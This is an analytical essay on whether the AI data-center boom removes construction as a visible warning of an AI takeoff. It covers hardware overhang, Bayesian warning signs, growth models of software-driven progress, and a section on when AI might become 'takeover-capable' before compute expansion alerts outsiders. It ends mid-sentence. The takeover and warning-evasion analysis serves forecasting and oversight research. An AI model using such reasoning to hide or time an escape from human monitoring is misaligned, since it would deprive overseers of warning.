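# Does the AI data-center boom remove the warning that hardware construction would give of a takeoff?

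## The claim that early construction removes a warning

An AI data center is a building or campus that holds tens of thousands of specialized chips and the equipment that powers and cools them. AI companies develop their systems there and run them for customers. Since 2024, the largest companies have been building campuses that need as much electricity as whole cities, and their AI systems have taken over much of the companies' own programming. If AI systems come to do most of the research that improves AI, progress could become much faster. Writers on the subject call a period of such rapid progress a takeoff, or an intelligence explosion.

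If a takeoff required many new data centers, outsiders would see the construction and have time to respond. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers*, by the research organization Epoch AI. That is fast for heavy construction but slow compared with software. The boom may have removed this warning. If companies build the hardware first, for ordinary business reasons, no construction will mark the start of a takeoff.

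### Compute, and why people count it in gigawatts

Compute means the hardware that developers use to build and run AI systems, mainly AI chips in data centers. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of rules for slowing AI development, Gan (2026) treats compute as a developer's main input and stresses that its uses compete for the same chips. These uses include training, the long calculation that turns data into a working model. Before training, researchers run many smaller experiments to find out which ideas are worth a large run. Developers also use compute for inference, which means running a finished model, whether to answer a customer's question or to write code for the company's own engineers.

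Final training runs seem to be a small part of AI developers' research spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final runs behind its released models. The estimated shares for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were about 23% and 12%. These figures are shares of spending, not of calculations performed, and they cover only three companies. The split matters for a takeoff because an automated researcher is a running model, so its thinking counts as inference and its tests count as experiments. A developer could in principle run many automated researchers on chips spread over many sites, without any single building large enough for a record training run.

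Chips change every year, and companies seldom publish how many they own. But every chip needs power and cooling, and much of the equipment for both stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-center database describes how analysts count cooling units and fans in satellite photographs and read permits for backup generators to estimate how much electricity a site can use. By Epoch AI's comparison, 50 megawatts (MW) could power a small city like Albany, New York, and 1,000 MW, or 1 gigawatt (GW), could power San Diego.

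A gigawatt figure, though, can refer either to facility power, which covers everything on the site, or to chip power, which covers only the AI chips. For one current generation of Nvidia equipment at peak load, Epoch AI estimates that complete servers draw 1.53 times as much power as the chips inside them, that network switches and other computing equipment add 14% to that, and that cooling and electrical losses add another 40% to the resulting total. Facility power is then 2.44 times chip power, so only about 410 MW of each gigawatt of facility power reaches the chips.

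The amount of computing a gigawatt can power grows as chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the data sheet for a complete server to estimate that 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip commonly used as a yardstick, draw about 130 MW. According to the same document, chip performance per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a gigawatt of new chips does roughly two and a half times as much computing as a gigawatt of chips bought two years earlier.

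### Software-driven and compute-bound takeoffs

How much protection construction could give depends on what drives the takeoff. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) separates advances in hardware from advances in software, meaning algorithms, data, code and working methods. A company can use an improved AI system for further research almost at once, but more or better chips require "years-long manufacturing and construction cycles". *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives rough lengths for these delays: about three months to train a new leading model, many months to bring new chip technology into factories and produce chips in quantity, and years to build a new chip factory.

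In a software-driven takeoff, AI improves through better algorithms, data and code while the stock of compute stays roughly fixed. A compute-bound takeoff can continue only as fast as someone adds compute. A real takeoff might well fall between the two. In Gan's scenario, for instance, each software improvement speeds up the next while compute doubles every six months. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months, an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the developer ends with eight times the hardware it started with.

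### Warning time

Warning time is the interval between the first sign that distinguishes an approaching takeoff from ordinary progress and the point at which a response would come too late. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3115.16 (2013) likewise treats warnings as partly a function of the lead time they leave for action. In *Strategic Warning*, a study of why attacks surprise their victims, the American intelligence analyst Grabo writes that even three hours' notice leaves political leaders little time to reach new decisions and carry them out.

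Early construction may delay the first sign of a takeoff and bring forward the last moment when a response would be useful. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the second effect for two rival countries that agree to pause AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing. If the country that is behind cheats, it can use the extra chips to catch up. In the worked example, it would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months two years later, although the capability gap has not changed. These figures rest on assumed inputs and are not a forecast, but the mechanism is plausible. A larger stock of chips can therefore shorten warning time even if the signs are as good as before.

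### The claim in premises

Put as an argument, the claim runs like this:

1. A takeoff needs some quantity of compute.
2. The developer in whose data centers it begins will have that quantity beforehand, either in its installed stock (compute that is powered and working) or as committed capacity (compute not yet working, but with sites, power or chips under contracts so firm that it will probably arrive whatever happens in AI research).
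3. So nobody has to build anything new when the takeoff starts.
4. So outsiders get no notice of it from construction.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is about the compute that one developer can use. It is easy to read too much into this premise, because the figures in the news are often totals for the industry or the world. Epoch AI estimates that even OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Outsiders also cannot always tell which developer is using a given site, because developers rent much of their capacity and, as Epoch AI found in compiling its database, the arrangements are often secret.

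The "either ... or" in the premise also joins two rather different situations. Working machines are available today, but a takeoff that needs the committed capacity must wait for it to arrive. Because that capacity is already under contract, there is no new decision to build that an outsider might have noticed.

Military history offers a fairly close parallel. Grabo observes that large movements of troops and supplies, the easiest preparations to see, often begin weeks or months before an attack. Once they are complete, the attacker can strike at almost any time, and the last steps are small and easy to conceal. From December 1944 the Japanese watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East. They correctly judged that an attack would come and that the Soviet army would be ready at any time after 1 August 1945. Their army in Manchuria still had no immediate warning when the Soviets attacked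 around midnight on 8–9 August.

The Japanese did not know exactly when the attack would come, but they could already tell from the buildup that it was coming, because states do not routinely move armies across Siberia. Data centers differ because companies build them as part of their ordinary business. The boom could therefore deprive outsiders of both the delay that construction would have imposed and the information they would have gained from seeing it.

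### Lost delay

Suppose that a takeoff needs 5 GW and that new capacity takes two years from decision to use. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

A developer that owns 1 GW when its AI systems become capable of driving a takeoff must first add 4 GW. If it starts building that day and builds everything in parallel, the takeoff begins two years later. A developer that already owns 6 GW at that point has 1 GW more than it needs, so the takeoff begins at once, without any new construction.

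More generally, the delay is whatever time remains between the date when the software is ready and the date when enough hardware is ready, and it is zero if the hardware comes first. A developer with 1 GW working and 4 GW due in six months faces a delay of six months. This is why committed capacity shrinks the delay without abolishing it. (Writers on AI have long had a name for the extreme case, a hardware overhang, in which far more compute exists than the first powerful system needs.)

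The 5 GW requirement could change. If better software halves it to 2.5 GW, the small developer has to add only 1.5 GW, which it might manage to rent. The large developer owns 6 GW, but not all of it is free for research. In Gan's scenario, a developer at full speed gives half its compute to capabilities research and 45% to customers. On that split, the large developer has 3 GW working on the problem and must take another 2 GW from elsewhere, mostly from paying customers. That could be expensive and its customers might notice, but it would require no new construction.

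The example doesn't cover a takeoff that needs more compute at each stage. Suppose the first stage needs 5 GW, the second 10 GW and the third 20 GW. The developer with 6 GW can start the first stage immediately but has to build more capacity before the second. Early construction therefore removes the delay before a compute-bound takeoff starts, but not the later delays. Whether the later delays come soon enough to be useful depends on how dangerous the first stage already is.

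### Lost diagnostic value

Delay helps people only if they know they should be using it. A diagnostic sign is an observation that is much more likely if a takeoff is approaching than if it is not. The term comes from intelligence analysis. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a book of articles he first wrote for use inside the CIA, made diagnostic value a central test of evidence. His chapter on the *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* uses fever as an example. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have, because many illnesses cause fever.

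Heuer suggests asking, for each hypothesis, how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule turns the answers into a revised probability. An observer might start by giving a 5% chance that a takeoff is near. That figure and the ones that follow are again illustrations, not estimates.

Imagine first a world with little commercial demand for AI. A developer close to a takeoff would very probably start a huge building program (probability 0.9), and one that was not close would seldom have a reason to (0.1). The observer sees such a program begin:

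P(takeoff near, given construction) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 32%

The sign raises the probability of a takeoff from 5% to 32%. A takeoff is still less likely than not, but a government whose estimate rose that much would have good reason to start asking questions.

Now put the same observer in a boom. Companies are building because customers pay for inference and because their rivals are building. Construction on this scale is likely if a takeoff is near (0.95) and almost as likely if it is not (0.9):

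P(takeoff near, given construction) = (0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.0475 / 0.9025 ≈ 5.3%

The observer has learned almost nothing, even if the construction is larger and more visible than in the first case. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 9 in the first case and about 1.06 in the second.

The boom also makes a lack of construction less reassuring. Without a boom, an observer who saw no construction could lower the estimated probability of a takeoff from 5% to about 0.6%. With the boom's probabilities, the estimate would fall only to about 2.6% after the same observation, which an observer could hardly ever make during a boom.

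Treating every new campus as an alarm would not help. On the second set of numbers, about 19 in 20 alarms would be false, and Grabo records that repeated false alarms lead people to discount later ones. For at least a year before the Korean War, American intelligence received roughly one report a month that the North would attack on a stated date. The report for June 1950 got no more credence than the others.

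This calculation crudely treats construction as a single yes-or-no sign. A sudden departure from a published schedule, or a developer building far more than its customers could pay for, might be a better sign of a takeoff than construction alone.

Either loss can happen without the other. A developer with 1 GW in the middle of a boom still has to wait for its other 4 GW, but outsiders have no particular reason to think the wait has begun. A developer that built 6 GW of capacity years ago, for no apparent commercial purpose, faces no delay, but the construction would have alarmed people at the time, much as the trains crossing Siberia did.

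### The questions of fact

Logic alone cannot settle whether the premises hold.

- How much compute would a takeoff need, and how fast does better software reduce the amount?
- Can research labor stand in for scarce experiments? Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find that the plausibility of a takeoff on software alone depends crucially on this.
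- How much capacity is already working, how much is under firm contract, and how much of that will arrive on time?
- Which developer will control it, and how quickly could that developer move it from customers to research?
- How long does new capacity take for someone who starts from what exists today? *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists a version of this among its open research questions, for a state that builds data centers in secret.
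- Would anything about the construction look different if a takeoff were near? And if not, what else could outsiders watch, given that much of the relevant data, as Chan and colleagues point out, exists only inside the companies?

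## Conceptual arguments about hardware built before the software

The idea that the hardware might be built before the software is older than the data-center boom. In October 2010 Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg gave a conference talk about it, which Sandberg summarized in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). "Singularity" was then a common word for a transformation driven by self-improving AI.

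Shulman and Sandberg began with an argument popular among people who expected an intelligence explosion. It held that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing, would produce cheap processors as powerful as a human brain by about 2040. Human-level AI would follow within 30 years, and then an intelligence explosion. Critics objected to the middle step, because people could have a powerful computer and still not know how to write the program. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that if the critics were right, the takeoff would come later but more suddenly.

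### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

The argument starts from the point when someone has a working human-level AI. With more hardware, its owners can run it faster, make it more capable or run more copies. The speed of progress after that point therefore depends on how much hardware they can get.

If hardware is the limit, researchers roughly know how to write the program and are waiting for a big enough machine. They will build the AI as soon as they can afford a machine that is just big enough, so they will have little hardware left over for a second copy. The takeoff can then go only as fast as the supply of hardware grows.

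If software is the limit, hardware becomes powerful enough and then keeps getting cheaper for years while researchers search for the missing ideas. When they find them, one AI needs only a small part of the computing power a project can afford, so the project can run many copies at once. Sandberg called this surplus a hardware overhang.

Suppose that the price of computing halves every two years, and that a project with a constant budget can first afford the hardware for one AI in 2030. If the software is also ready in 2030, the project starts with one copy and reaches 1,024 by 2050, so people have 20 years to watch the number grow. If the software isn't ready until 2050, the project can run 1,024 copies on the first day.

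Shulman and Sandberg suspected that software was the limit. Since 1970 hardware had improved a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Much of the work also had to be done in sequence, since researchers cannot plan the next experiment until they have the results of the last. Shulman and Sandberg doubted that 10,000 people could do in one year what 1,000 people could do in ten.

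Evidence since then has given more support to the view that hardware limits AI progress. OpenAI, for example, admitted in 2023 that it had not expected scale to matter as much as it did. But a developer that needs every chip it can afford can still have an overhang, contrary to the 2010 reasoning, because training a leading model takes far more chips than running one copy of it. If the developer trains a model on 100,000 chips and each copy needs 100 chips to run, it can run 1,000 copies on the day training ends. (These numbers are also invented.)

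*Hardware overhang*, a short reference page by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, defines the term as a situation in which people can divert large quantities of hardware to running powerful AI systems as soon as the software exists. If the software instead arrives while hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AI will be expensive and remain rare for a while. Under this definition, the hardware could already be in use for something else, as long as its owners can switch it over.

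Sandberg argued that a late software breakthrough would surprise most institutions almost by definition, and that few people would pay for years to maintain protections against something that seemed unlikely. He mentioned slowing Moore's law as a possible precaution but doubted that anyone would want to do it.

### Whether moving sooner leaves less hardware waiting

OpenAI drew a lesson from the same idea that was more convenient for an AI developer. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) argued that a gradual transition to AGI (artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI generally smarter than humans) would give people time to understand the technology and regulate it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in it that many at the company thought it safest for AGI to come soon and take off slowly, partly because an early arrival would leave "less of a compute overhang"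 (full text reprinted in the LessWrong forum thread *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*).

Altman used the same premise from 2010, but he was running a company that wanted to move fast, and the premise gave the company a safety argument for doing so. Sandberg had already listed faster work on software as a possible response, although he thought it would be very hard.

Sympathetic writers later filled in the missing steps. They argued that a slow takeoff is safer because laws and safety research can keep up with it, and because developers can use each generation of models to help make the next one safe. They also argued that a takeoff is more likely to be slow if it starts soon. In 2023 only a handful of companies led the field, all of them Western, and they needed so much compute that everyone knew who they were. There was also less spare hardware than there would be later, when a new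 computing technology, a rush of capital or the end of a ban on large training runs might add compute abruptly. These writers conceded that a late, slow takeoff would be safer still, so their case depends on the claim that a late takeoff probably would not be slow.

Whether the trade is worthwhile also depends on how much time a developer gives up and how much it gets back. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher quoted in the LessWrong thread, gave an example in which faster progress takes away a year now but adds half a year close to the dangerous period. The gain equals the loss if time in that period is twice as valuable as time now. More generally, the trade is worthwhile only if the ratio of the value of later time to the value of time now exceeds the ratio of time lost to time gained. Christiano thought later time was much more valuable, but he still judged that faster progress had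 probably been doing net harm since around GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

A blunter objection is that no company can choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. If a company brings AGI forward and the technology then allows a fast takeoff, the company has shortened the time before AGI without slowing the takeoff.

Readers of the thread disagreed about what Altman meant by an overhang. One had always used the term for a situation in which a new algorithm could produce transformative AI before developers had scaled up their compute as far as they could. On that meaning, short timelines imply a large overhang, because the biggest technology companies had hardly begun to spend by early 2023. They were worth about $1 trillion, while the final training run of a leading model cost around $40 million, by one estimate. The same reader suggested that Altman's claim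 would be true if "overhang" instead meant the gap between the compute that developers use to build the first AGI and the smaller amount that a more efficient design would need.

A year later, in February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion for making more AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, pointed out that the plan would enlarge the overhang Altman had claimed to worry about. Lovely did not expect Altman to get the money, but even 1% of it would have nearly doubled the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment.

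In replies to the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the chip plan invalidated the whole justification for OpenAI's strategy. Scott Alexander, also a blogger, had the impression that the company did care about safety, but only as far as this was compatible with scaling up as fast as possible. Among those who defended Altman, one commenter imagined that he wanted special chips for OpenAI so that it would have a safe lead at the critical moment. Another replied that the plan seemed to be to build many more factories around the world, which was unlikely to give one company a lead.

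The best defense, from a separate discussion, compares steady building with a long pause followed by sudden buying. If nobody invested in AI for 20 years while the price of computing halved every two and a half years, computing would become 256 times cheaper. Hardware that once cost $7 trillion would cost about $27 billion, and a company that discovered the right algorithm could buy an enormous amount at once. If developers instead put each new chip to work on AI as it leaves the factory, they find out what goes wrong at each scale along the way.

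Critics replied that Altman's plan should be compared with its realistic alternative, an AI industry with fewer chips, and that AI research would have continued in either case.

The critics seem to be right, although not in every case. Suppose a developer's stock of compute doubles every year and the software for a takeoff is four years away. The developer will have 16 times its present stock when the software is ready, or 8 times if researchers work faster and need only three years. On these assumptions, Altman's 2023 argument is sound, because developing the software faster means that less hardware has been built by the time it is ready.

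If a chip program doubles the developer's stock at every date and the extra chips bring the software forward by six months, the developer has about 23 times its present stock when the software is ready (2 × 2^3.5), compared with 16 times without the program. The extra chips would have to bring the software forward by a full year to keep the figure at 16. Doubling the stock therefore reduces the overhang only if it saves more time than the stock normally takes to double. That might happen if researchers are severely short of compute for experiments, which is among the things models of software progress are used to estimate.

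The same logic counts against a pause that stops research but lets construction continue. In Gan's model, a developer that pauses has more compute when it reaches each later level of capability. A reader of the AI Impacts blog argued that AI may be unusual in this respect. In many technologies, nothing accumulates during a pause because research on the technology is itself the bottleneck, whereas compute could keep getting cheaper even if work on the most advanced AI stopped.

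### Takeover before a tenfold expansion

The AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Alex Mallen asked whether a leading developer could build AI capable of taking over before AI labor had massively expanded compute production. If so, people might never see the expansion that would have alarmed them.

A takeover here means that some coalition, which could include people, gains effective control of most resources. An AI is takeover-capable if it would have more than a 25% chance of achieving this if nobody else had powerful AI. A massive expansion means that AI causes compute production to exceed ten times what the existing trend would give, either because AI systems do the work or because they earn the money that pays for it. Growth that investors finance in the hope of later profits does not count, and neither does converting a factory from phone chips to AI chips.

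Greenblatt and Mallen think an expansion on this scale would protect outsiders in several ways. Their example is a developer that speeds up chip production enormously by selling AI labor to ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chip factories depend on. The world would see very clearly that AI was transforming the economy. The developer would also need many new chip factories, which take so long to build that progress would slow in the meantime. And it would need its suppliers' cooperation, so ASML and the Dutch government could demand a say in what happened next.

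Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives some independent support for the point about delay. It estimates that each further tenfold increase in compute significantly lengthens the time between starting a project and deploying its product. Investors facing uncertain returns then prefer to expand in smaller steps and see how much each one earns.

A software-driven takeoff would avoid all this, but Greenblatt and Mallen list other ways to avoid it. Ordinary progress might be fast enough at the critical point. A single large algorithmic advance might be enough, as might a one-time acceleration from automated research that doesn't lead to further acceleration. A developer with plenty of revenue or eager investors could buy many more chips from existing factories. A developer with no serious competitors could proceed slowly.

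Greenblatt and Mallen estimate a roughly 75% chance that takeover-capable AI is feasible without the massive expansion, assuming that AI systems better than the top human experts arrive before 2040. They put the chance that it is actually built without the expansion at about 60%, but don't restate the assumption. The second figure is not much lower because they expect developers to skip a slow, difficult expansion if they can. If both figures rest on the same assumption, developers would skip the expansion in about 80% of the cases where they could. Greenblatt and Mallen call the estimates an inside view that they may well revise. They are also unsure whether a threefold expansion would have the same effects as a tenfold one.

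One commenter argued that existing AI might already count as takeover-capable, because a company or country guaranteed a monopoly on powerful AI would have a huge advantage. Greenblatt agreed that the notion was problematic. Another definition from the discussion fits the question of warning better, because it is close to the point at which warning time runs out. Under that definition, AI is takeover-capable once no plausible action on known human institutions within a few months would be enough to prevent a takeover.

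The main objection to the probabilities came from a reader who saw no reason for software to pull away from hardware just when AI becomes capable of a takeover. The reader argued that AI had progressed because hardware, algorithms and spending all grew together, and that building hardware had always been slower than improving algorithms, so the trend already reflected that slowness.

Greenblatt answered with a rough estimate that algorithms were improving three- to fourfold a year, while hardware grew fourfold and research labor about 1.6-fold. He had discounted the labor figure because people working in parallel partly get in each other's way. Automated labor could keep improving algorithms on the same machines if labor drives most of the progress, but it would soon stall if hardware does. He put the chance that a software-driven takeoff is feasible at roughly 50%. He acknowledged an error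 in his first calculation, and a reader's corrected version came out close to the threshold between acceleration and slowdown.

The historical record cannot settle this disagreement. Hardware and labor grew in the same years, so nobody has observed algorithms improving for long on a fixed stock of hardware. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare urgently, but even they say there is only preliminary evidence that a software-driven takeoff is possible. Greenblatt and Mallen's figures are best read as the judgment of two well-informed people.

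The current boom does not count as the expansion Greenblatt and Mallen have in mind, because they measure from the existing trend and exclude growth that rests on investors' hopes. This should make their sign better evidence of a takeoff than a new data-center campus, but outsiders would have to work out how much of the growth AI had paid for. Greenblatt and Mallen expect a mixture of revenue, speculation and direct AI labor to drive it.

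### Hardware that is idle, busy or for sale

Few machines seem to be sitting unused in 2026, although the word "overhang" suggests that many would be. In late March, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models began hitting their five-hour usage limits within 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that rents for four-year-old H100 chips had been falling but began to rise sharply. Chips that old would normally be near retirement.

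Keeping all hardware in use rules out an overhang only if the term is limited to idle hardware. A chip that serves customers today can run an automated researcher tomorrow if its owner accepts the loss of revenue. This weakens the argument that steady building prevents an overhang because every new chip is used immediately. A developer could keep every chip busy for years and still be building up an overhang.

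A developer can gain only a limited amount of research compute by diverting it from customers. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the developer uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research. Abandoning its customers completely would raise that share to 95%, which is not quite double. Any further increase has to come from compute outside the developer's existing supply.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. A developer with enough money can rent or buy some of the rest. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic got that capacity without anyone having to build a new campus. The deal became public, but a deal that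 size can have an ordinary commercial explanation.

Developers can also buy newly made chips, and existing factories had room to make more. When Greenblatt and Mallen wrote, AI chips took up only around 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. TSMC could in principle have multiplied its output of AI chips more than sixfold by making fewer chips for phones and other products, which would not have counted as a massive expansion.

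The 2010 argument therefore still holds even if no hardware is idle, but the first AI's owners would have to get hardware for the extra copies by turning customers away or outbidding other buyers. Greenblatt and Mallen's argument depends on existing production, plus what other factories can add by converting, being enough, and not on idle machines. Altman's claim about a smaller overhang is the weakest, because it was about AGI arriving before much hardware had accumulated, and OpenAI's own data-center capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later.

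The supply of hardware that developers can buy quickly is shrinking. Second Thoughts describes chip-making capacity that can be converted to AI as one of the overhangs that made the boom possible, and expects AI to be using most of the world's advanced chip production by 2030. Memory may run short sooner. One analyst it cites forecasts that AI will take more than half of memory production in 2026 and 69% in 2027. Epoch AI sees a similar limit for compute already in use. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple their stock every year while the total triples, they will hold about 80% within five years. To keep quadrupling after that, they would need the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year.

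A compute-bound takeoff that began after that point would have to wait for new factories, which would restore some of the delay. The wait might not restore the warning, because ordinary customers would also need new factories by then, and an outsider would learn about as little from a fab under construction as from a data center now.

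## Growth models of a takeoff on a fixed stock of compute

Economists study whether a takeoff could run on existing chips by modeling the growth of AI software with compute held constant and AI systems replacing human researchers. If progress speeds up under those conditions, a takeoff could happen without new hardware, but if it slows down, the developer would eventually have to build more.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In that model, more researchers find ideas faster, but each discovery can make the next one harder. Industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep progress steady. AI could be different because the software can itself do research, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next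 one.

### More researchers, harder problems

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) includes a toy example. A developer has enough hardware to run one automated researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers.

Suppose that the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18. Two researchers need three months for the second, and four researchers need four and a half months for the third. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes 50% longer than the last. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still. Efficiency would then become infinite after eight months, which is impossible, so the assumptions must fail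 before then.

Improvements get harder to find in both versions, but progress still accelerates if each doubling of software quality takes less than twice as much work as the one before. The returns to research effort, r, measure this as the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the toy example, r is about 0.6 when progress slows and 1.7 when it accelerates.

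### The equation behind the 17-month estimate

Chan and colleagues write the same contest as an equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is software quality and E is the amount of effective research labor. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better.

Once AI systems do all the research, E depends on A. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many copies, E doubles. Chan and colleagues assume that E also rises in proportion to A when improvements make the systems more capable rather than more numerous, though they call this assumption potentially questionable. With E = kA for some constant k, the equation becomes:

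dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(1/A) · dA/dt = c · A^(λ−β)

The growth rate increases with A only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

For their worked example, Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for three fields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, the recent pace at which better software has halved the compute needed for training. A tenfold speed-up requires log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine and add up the time:

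4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

| Doublings completed | Length of the latest doubling (months) | Months since the start | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 1.7 times |
| 4 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 2.9 times |
| 6 | 1.1 | 15.1 | 5.1 times |
| 8 | 0.7 | 16.7 | 8.7 times |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11.4 times |

A developer that ordered a new campus on the first day might not have it working before progress was ten times faster.

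The acceleration would also be hard to notice at first. After eight months, progress is only 1.7 times as fast as at the start. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of current software progress, covering everything from training methods to the tools around a model. Two of these estimates are improvements of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, which differ by a factor of about 1.8 as exponential growth rates. Eight months of acceleration could therefore go unnoticed, because estimates of the current rate already differ by more than that.

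Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation leaves out any limit from compute or data. The acceleration also can't continue indefinitely, because r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

### Estimates of r from years when compute was growing

No one has observed AI systems doing all of their own research, so economists estimate r from research done by humans. If software and research effort both grow at steady rates, the equation implies that r equals the growth rate of software divided by that of research effort. Epoch AI used this method to estimate r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson, who collected the estimates, also give 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Chan and colleagues' example is based on three estimates with central values from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the 90% intervals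 include values below 1.

Because compute grew over the same years, some of the progress that the method credits to researchers may have come from their extra machines. Some discoveries, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, also bring large gains only when training uses a lot of compute. A developer with a fixed stock can't move up to a new scale to get such gains. For both reasons, Chan and colleagues warn that r would be lower in a takeoff on fixed compute than the historical data suggest.

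The error could be large enough to reverse the result. Chan and colleagues took their values from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). According to the Effective Altruism Forum's automatically generated summary of that work, Ho and Whitfill also did a calculation in which compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input. If compute stays fixed and only labor grows, returns fall to roughly a third of their previous value, which is below 1.

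If the same cut applies to the 17-month example, λ drops from 1.40 to about 0.47 and each doubling takes about 46% longer than the last. The first three doublings then take almost 21 months instead of about 10.5.

Other omissions lower the estimates of r. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools and fine-tuning. They also count researchers without regard to ability, although many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Eth and Davidson first put r at roughly 1 to 4 after allowing for post-training gains, then lowered it to about 0.5 to 2 for constant hardware, a range with the threshold well inside it.

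### Simulations with constant compute

Davidson and Houlden turned this uncertainty into probabilities in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). (Forethought is a research organization.) Their simulation starts when a developer replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. From then on, the developer's compute stays constant. The simulation runs many times with different values for four inputs:

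| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort (r), with compute fixed | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in the pace of progress when parallel labor doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden found about a 60% chance that the takeoff would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means the combined progress from better software and more compute in a year at recent rates. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so with compute fixed, three years of total progress require six years of software progress.

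The immediate speed-up accounts for much of these results. In Chan and colleagues' example, the takeoff starts at the old pace and then accelerates, whereas Davidson and Houlden's median takeoff is eight times faster as soon as the AI researchers start. Even with r below 1, such a speed-up could bring a lot of progress before it faded. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold within a year.

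Their median for r has a weaker basis. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's 1.4 for image recognition. They double it because better training also makes systems more capable, and raise it again, to about 4, for improvements made after training. They then lower it to 3 because the number of experiments will no longer grow with the hardware, and to 1.7 because researchers will have no new scale of hardware to exploit. Finally, they subtract 0.5 for the easy discoveries that people will have made by 2030. Applying only the two reductions for fixed hardware to the original 1.4 would give about 0.6. Acceleration at the median therefore depends on the upward adjustments, which are based on small experiments, studies of human productivity and a good deal of judgment. Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the exact numbers.

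When Davidson and Houlden accounted for the months it takes to train each new model, the simulation's probabilities hardly changed, because a developer could use part of every efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. In another version, where AI takes over research gradually instead of all at once, the chance of compressing more than ten years of progress into one rises to about 32%.

A more important assumption in the simulation is that labor can always make up for a shortage of experiments, though at a falling rate. Critics of the idea of a software-driven takeoff dispute this assumption.

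### Whether thinking can replace experiments

An automated researcher's ideas need testing, however good they are. If every advance takes a certain amount of compute for tests, beyond some point extra researchers would only be waiting for compute.

Whitfill and Wu put this objection into a formula in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They write the rate of software improvement as:

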